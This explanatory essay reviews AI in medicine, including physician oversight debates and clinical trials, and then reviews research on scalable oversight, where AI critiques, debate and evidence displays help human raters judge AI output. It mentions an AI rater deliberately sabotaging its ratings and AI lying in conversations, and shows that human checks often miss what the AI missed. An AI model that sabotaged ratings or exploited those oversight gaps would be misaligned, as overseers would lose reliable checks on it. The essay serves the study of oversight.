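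The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) says that doctors remain responsible for weighing risks and for fitting decisions to a patient's circumstances and goals. It does not aim to preserve every task doctors now perform, and it gives them a part in defining "where human oversight remains essential". That leaves room for tasks where oversight is not essential, but the framework offers no test for identifying them. Both sides have interests at stake. The AMA represents the profession whose work is in question, while the *JAMA* paper was co-written by someone who runs a company that provides care with AI and by an investor in that company and in OpenAI.

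Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book on AI in health care, accepts that AI will often beat doctors when given well-prepared facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. But in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), Wachter says that the *JAMA* article gives too little weight to what doctors do besides diagnosing and choosing treatment. Wachter had also pointed to the trial by Bean and colleagues, in which ordinary people got much less help from LLMs than the models could give when they had a full description.

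Emanuel and co-author Abe Baker-Butler reply in the same piece that participants in that trial were describing somebody else's symptoms, and that a patient with the worst headache of their life would say so. They prefer a study of 461 real visits, in which an AI questioned patients in an online chat and recommended treatment. The AI's recommendations were better than those of the doctors, who could see what it had recommended. This answers the complaint that AI succeeds only on prepared cases. It is less clear evidence that supervision made treatment worse, because the doctors may not have read the AI's recommendations, and the study did not compare how well patients recovered.

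Sumant Ranji presses this last point in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, noting that the LLM tool in the second Kenyan trial improved the records without a detectable effect on treatment failure. The objection is sound, but it applies to both sides, since there is as little evidence that patients recover better when a doctor supervises a highly accurate AI as there is that they recover better without supervision. The insulin trial suggests looking for that evidence first in a narrow task with a measurable result, where an error shows up in the next blood test.

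### Judging work that people could not do themselves

A doctor who reviews an AI's treatment plan could have written one. People who check the output of advanced AI systems increasingly could not have produced it. This matters for safety because developers train LLMs partly on people's ratings of their answers. If raters cannot distinguish a right answer from a convincing wrong one, training will reward answers for being convincing. Research on using AI to help people judge AI is known as scalable oversight or amplified oversight. Three kinds of help are common:

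- A critique comes from a second AI that points out faults in the output. The person has only to check whether each fault is real, which may be easier than finding it.
- In a debate, two AIs defend opposite answers. The hope is that a false claim is hard to defend against an opponent who can expose it.
- An evidence display shows what the AI found, such as search results and quotations, and leaves the conclusion to the person.

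All three rely on the idea behind verifiable explanations, that checking an answer can take less skill or effort than producing it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) summarises the early results, which were mixed. OpenAI's CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the AI alone. Debate helped only when the debaters knew something the judge did not.

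Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, compared several kinds of help on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Raters recruited online judged whether each sentence was accurate. An AI fact-checker that could search the web was right 87.7% of the time, and the raters' majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters did better, with 71.3% right against the AI's 60.5%. Using the raters' votes on those sentences and the AI's judgement on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

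The team then gave other raters different parts of the AI's output for the low-confidence sentences:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |
| Two opposing arguments (debate) | No significant change | No significant change |

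Only the evidence display helped raters when the AI was right without doing harm when the AI was wrong. The debate condition was a weak test of debate, because nobody had trained the AI to argue both sides and raters had at least twice as much text to read as in any other condition.

When a larger group saw the evidence display, combining their votes with the AI's judgements raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Part of that gain may have come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round with more experienced raters, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy. Jain and colleagues also chose the confidence cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which tends to make the result look better than it is.

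Much of this repeats older findings with a modern AI and a realistic task. Bansal and colleagues had already found that explanations tend to help when the AI is right and mislead when it is wrong. Miller had proposed offering evidence without a recommendation, and research on deferral had shown that it helps to send people the cases a machine handles badly. Jain and colleagues add that the best kind of help depends on people's experience and which cases they receive.

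Two follow-ups also led by Jain suggest that the success does not transfer easily to other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,586 questions ranging from graduate-level science to detecting deception. Combining human and AI answers by confidence raised accuracy from the AI's 68.9% to just 69.3%. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which ones. On the questions where the AI was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, but mostly because they adopted right answers from the two shown.

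Dividing a question into parts and having people answer those the AI was unsure about helped with long documents and factual searches, but not with detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because the parts covered the topic of a conversation rather than whether the AI in it was deceiving someone. A reviewer can answer every part correctly and still miss a problem if the AI left it out of the list of parts.

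In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), 416 raters judged 3,957 items, including AI agents' plans that might be unsafe and conversations in which an AI might be lying. Each human answer was the most common choice among three raters. One kind of help showed up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet in random order, and the other had Gemini divide the task into parts. The percentages for items where the AI was right follow from the team's other figures:

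| Human accuracy | AI right | AI wrong | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help (compared with Sonnet) | 76% | 37% | 62.5% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 84% | 21% | 61.7% |
| No help (compared with Gemini) | 78% | 36% | 62.5% |
| Task divided by Gemini | 89% | 22% | 64.5% |

With Gemini's help, people became more accurate overall but much less likely to be right where Gemini was wrong, which made them less useful as a check on it. They also recognised fewer of the detailed unsafe plans, 81.2% and 84.9% with help compared with 89.7% without it. The experiment did not separate the effect of the help from other differences between the groups, so the exact changes are uncertain, but they are consistent with the earlier experiments in which people missed what an AI had missed.

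Choosing perfectly between the unaided raters' answers and Sonnet's would have given 78.0% accuracy, against 65.3% for Sonnet alone, so the raters had a good deal to contribute. But Shi and colleagues tried many rules for choosing between human and AI answers, and on average even the best rules did slightly worse than always using whichever source was better overall.

Jain and colleagues argue that people should stay involved even if AI raters become more accurate. Human values change, so an AI may need to ask people what they want in new situations, and an AI rater might deliberately sabotage its ratings. Only the sabotage argument requires people to be better at finding errors, because human raters who tend to repeat an AI's mistakes will offer little protection if those mistakes are deliberate.

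Testing such protection will also get harder. Every experiment here compared raters' judgements with answers the researchers already knew, and experts will have few such answers for work beyond their own abilities. Researchers can still plant errors in an AI's work and count how many the raters find. But that would measure how well people catch errors the researchers can think of, and an AI more capable than the researchers may make different kinds.
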